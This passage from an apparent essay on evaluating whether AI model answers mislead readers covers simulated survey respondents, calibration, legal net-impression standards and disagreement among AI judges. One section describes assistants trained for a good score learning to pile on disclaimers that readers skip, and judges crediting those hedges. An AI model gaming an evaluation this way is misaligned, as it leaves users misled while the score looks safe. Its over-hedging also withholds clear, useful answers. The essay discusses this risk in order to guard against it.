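Some results are encouraging. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs acting as synthetic consumers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. The synthetic consumers reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. But the researchers work for PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, and predicting what people will misunderstand may be harder than predicting whether they would buy a product.

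Experiments are a closer comparison, because the impression score is a difference between two groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to repeat published experiments with AI models in place of people. In the largest, which covered 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people.

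Those are the highest rates for any model, and they may come from different models. A model with both rates would flag about 81 of 100 misleading answers and 83 of 100 harmless ones, so a significant result from it would not be evidence that an answer misleads.

Models also tend to exaggerate effects. Hullman and colleagues report this for two large sets of experiments, and *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a similar finding about rewritten headlines. Simulated readers could easily turn a 10-point difference between the gym answer and its control into a 30-point one, since that comparison is much like comparing a headline with its rewrite. The same paper cites SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets on which the best models scored only 40.8 out of 100 for matching the answers of groups of people.

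The measured size of an effect also depends on which model rates it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), four models rated how misleading Chinese news headlines were on a five-point scale. In all 29 pairs of real headlines, every model rated the manipulative one as more misleading. But the same change of framing raised the average rating by 1.06 points for DeepSeek and only 0.33 for LongCat. Models may therefore be better at choosing the more misleading of two answers than at estimating how many people an answer misleads.

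Another weakness is that simulated people agree with each other too much. According to the Pew Research Center, earlier studies found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. The center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal. This is a serious problem for a test of misleading answers, because the law protects a significant minority of readers. If 15% of people misread an answer, a simulation in which nearly everyone reads it correctly would not detect the problem.

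Imitating particular people doesn't reliably solve this. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Bigger models didn't help. The researchers' company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Still, the larger errors are relevant here because a question about what someone took from a newly written answer is itself new.

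Models also read differently from people. A person may stop reading a mushroom recipe before the warning at the end, while a model normally processes the whole text. *KnowledgeGain* partly addresses this difference by having the simulated reader form a short memory of the article and answer from that memory alone. It also adjusts the simulation to match real readers' answers as closely as possible, so the method still requires real readers.

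Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct a larger simulated one. In a simple version, 1,000 simulated members read the gym answer and 70% expect a refund. The researcher also asks 100 real people and simulates the same 100. If 62 of the people expect a refund but 71 of their simulations do, the simulation is 9 points too high, so the researcher lowers the 70% estimate to 61%. The estimate for the control needs its own correction.

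The savings may be modest. If the simulated answers correlate at 0.5 with the real ones, even unlimited simulations would make 100 people only about as informative as 133 people without simulations.

*Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation* (Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri, 2026) proposes a limited role for simulation in preparing surveys for lawsuits. According to a summary by the Brattle Group, the consulting firm where all three work, simulation could be used early in a case, for example to help show whether subgroups are likely to differ, but the survey itself would still use human respondents.

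The same division of labor makes sense for assistants. Models can suggest takeaways, try out the wording of questions and pick answers worth testing. They are probably better at suggesting takeaways than at diagnosing faults. In Yi's benchmark, models matched most of the reference interpretations, but the best score for recognizing omission or selective presentation, achieved by Claude Fable 5, was only 0.46 out of 1. The published impression score should come from people, or from a simulation that researchers have calibrated against people reading the same answers.

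### An answer is not an advertisement

One could argue that rules for advertisers don't belong in a test of assistants. Kraft stood to sell more cheese if parents misunderstood its commercials, but the company behind an assistant usually gains nothing when a gym member wrongly expects a refund, and there may be no seller at all.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) answers part of this objection by noting that the form of a deception, whether verbal, written or visual, is "immaterial" in law. But it covers online fraud and misleading interfaces, so its argument still assumes a business trying to get something from the consumer.

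The legal tests describe how people interpret a text they read once, and they also set out when a company is responsible for misleading them. An evaluator needs only the first part. A gym member will interpret "refunds are available" in much the same way whether the gym, Google or a friend wrote it. The seller's motive matters for responsibility, because it is reasonable to be strict with a company that profits from a misunderstanding. An evaluator can report that an answer misled 44 more readers in 100 than a clear answer would have, without accusing anyone of deception.

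### Answers change from one user and run to the next

The difficulties the FTC had with DirecTV's many advertisements would be worse with an AI assistant, because its wording varies. Repeated runs give some idea of the problem. Fogliato and colleagues audited GPT-5.5 in 120 conversations, with another model playing the user. They found no deception in 82% of the conversations, and three repeats with the same scenarios gave 82% to 87%. When they changed the model playing the user, the share rose above 90%. The rate was fairly stable from run to run but depended on how the simulated user behaved.

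An impression score applies to one answer. To score the assistant, an evaluator has to sample questions, ask each one several times, and record the account, location, date and device. Suppose the assistant answers the gym question 20 times. If the 12 answers that leave out the limit score 44 each and the 8 that state it clearly score 0, the average for that question is 26.4 points.

Evaluators should also spread the readers over many answers. Having ten people read each of 20 answers reveals much more about the assistant than having 200 people read one, which gives a precise result for that answer alone. With many answers, the confidence interval has to allow for differences between answers as well as between readers.

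### The evaluator can choose a convenient reader

Someone judging an answer can steer the verdict by imagining a hurried beginner if they want it to fail or a careful expert if they want it to pass. Reasonable people can also choose different readers in good faith, as Canadian lawyers' disagreement over the credulous consumer shows.

An evaluator who describes the reader before generating the answer can't adjust the description to suit the result, which would be the worst abuse. Surveying real people also helps, because the evaluator chooses whom to recruit but not what they conclude. When the choice of reader is open, the survey can include more than one group. For the savings account that "pays 5%" for only the first three months, the evaluator could survey experienced savers and first-time savers separately. A score of 5 points for one group and 35 for the other would be more useful than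 an argument about which is the average reader.

Someone still has to choose the reader by writing the screening questions, and a company with records of who uses its product can do that better than an outsider. But anyone who objects to the choice can repeat the survey with a different kind of reader.

### Raters disagree about what a text implies

AI judges disagree a great deal, even with detailed instructions. Fogliato and colleagues gave the same 120 conversations to two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judges passed almost the same share of conversations, 82% and 80%, but disagreed about 26 of them. Both judges failed only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them failed.

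The choice of judge also changed which system looked best:

| Judge | GPT-5.5's pass rate | Opus 4.7's pass rate | Grok 4.3's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still gave different verdicts on 20 conversations when asked for one overall judgment instead of ten separate ones. When both failed the same conversation, they mostly named similar faults. They differed mainly over whether a conversation was bad enough to fail. Fogliato and colleagues expect stricter instructions to produce more agreement, but point out that the agreement would reflect choices built into the instructions.

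This is a good reason not to ask raters whether an answer is misleading. In the procedure above, readers say how much money they expect to get back, so they don't have to decide what counts as misleading. If 62 readers expect a refund and 38 don't, that split is the result and shouldn't be corrected as if it were an error.

Some of the disagreement moves to the second step, where people predict what readers will take away from the answer. It matters less there, because an unlikely prediction will turn out wrong when readers see the answer. A takeaway that nobody predicted is a bigger risk, so readers should first say in their own words what they took from the answer.

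### Assistants could learn to add warnings that nobody reads

Assistants trained to score well may start adding "terms and conditions apply" to everything. Many products already carry a general warning, such as ChatGPT's "can make mistakes", but Gillis and colleagues doubt that such a notice would protect a company when people reasonably rely on the answer. They cite the FTC's case against FleetCor, which advertised fuel savings. The court held that "the tiny, inscrutable print of the disclaimers does not cure the net impression".

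A warning that people skip won't change what they believe, so it won't improve an answer's score in a survey of readers. In the FTC's experiment with testimonials, even bold warnings on every page had little effect, and an impression score would have shown that. An AI judge is more likely to credit a warning that people would skip, because it reads every word. Fogliato and colleagues partly guard against this by giving no credit for a bare hedge that is inconsistent with the rest of the response.

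Too many warnings can also create false beliefs. An answer so full of conditions that members think they can't cancel would get an excellent score on refunds. The survey should therefore also test whether readers know something true and important, such as that they can cancel at any time. If 95 of 100 readers of the control know this, but only 70 of 100 readers of the heavily qualified answer do, the warnings have caused harm that the refund question would not detect.

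### The law does not supply a passing score

Judges can decide that an advertisement misleads a significant minority without naming a percentage, but a developer deciding whether to release a product may need one. Gillis and colleagues faced the same problem when they turned the ban on unfair practices into a formula. Whether a lending model passed could depend on how much accuracy the evaluator would give up for a given reduction in the disparity between groups, and regulators had never specified that amount.

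American tribunals have often accepted about 10%, after subtracting the control group's rate, as enough to show that people were misled. That figure is a rough guide, but it would be a poor universal cutoff for assistants because a 5-point score on the dose of a children's medicine is more alarming than a 40-point score on a gym's opening hours. A developer could set a limit for each kind of question before testing, with the lowest limits for health, safety and money.

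An evaluator can compare two versions of an assistant without setting a cutoff, but the difference between them must be larger than the noise. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between systems as decisive if it is smaller than the change caused by switching to another reasonable way of measuring. Suppose one version scores 23 points on the gym question and the next scores 18. If rewording the control moves either score by 8 points, the 5-point drop is not good evidence that the new version misleads fewer people.
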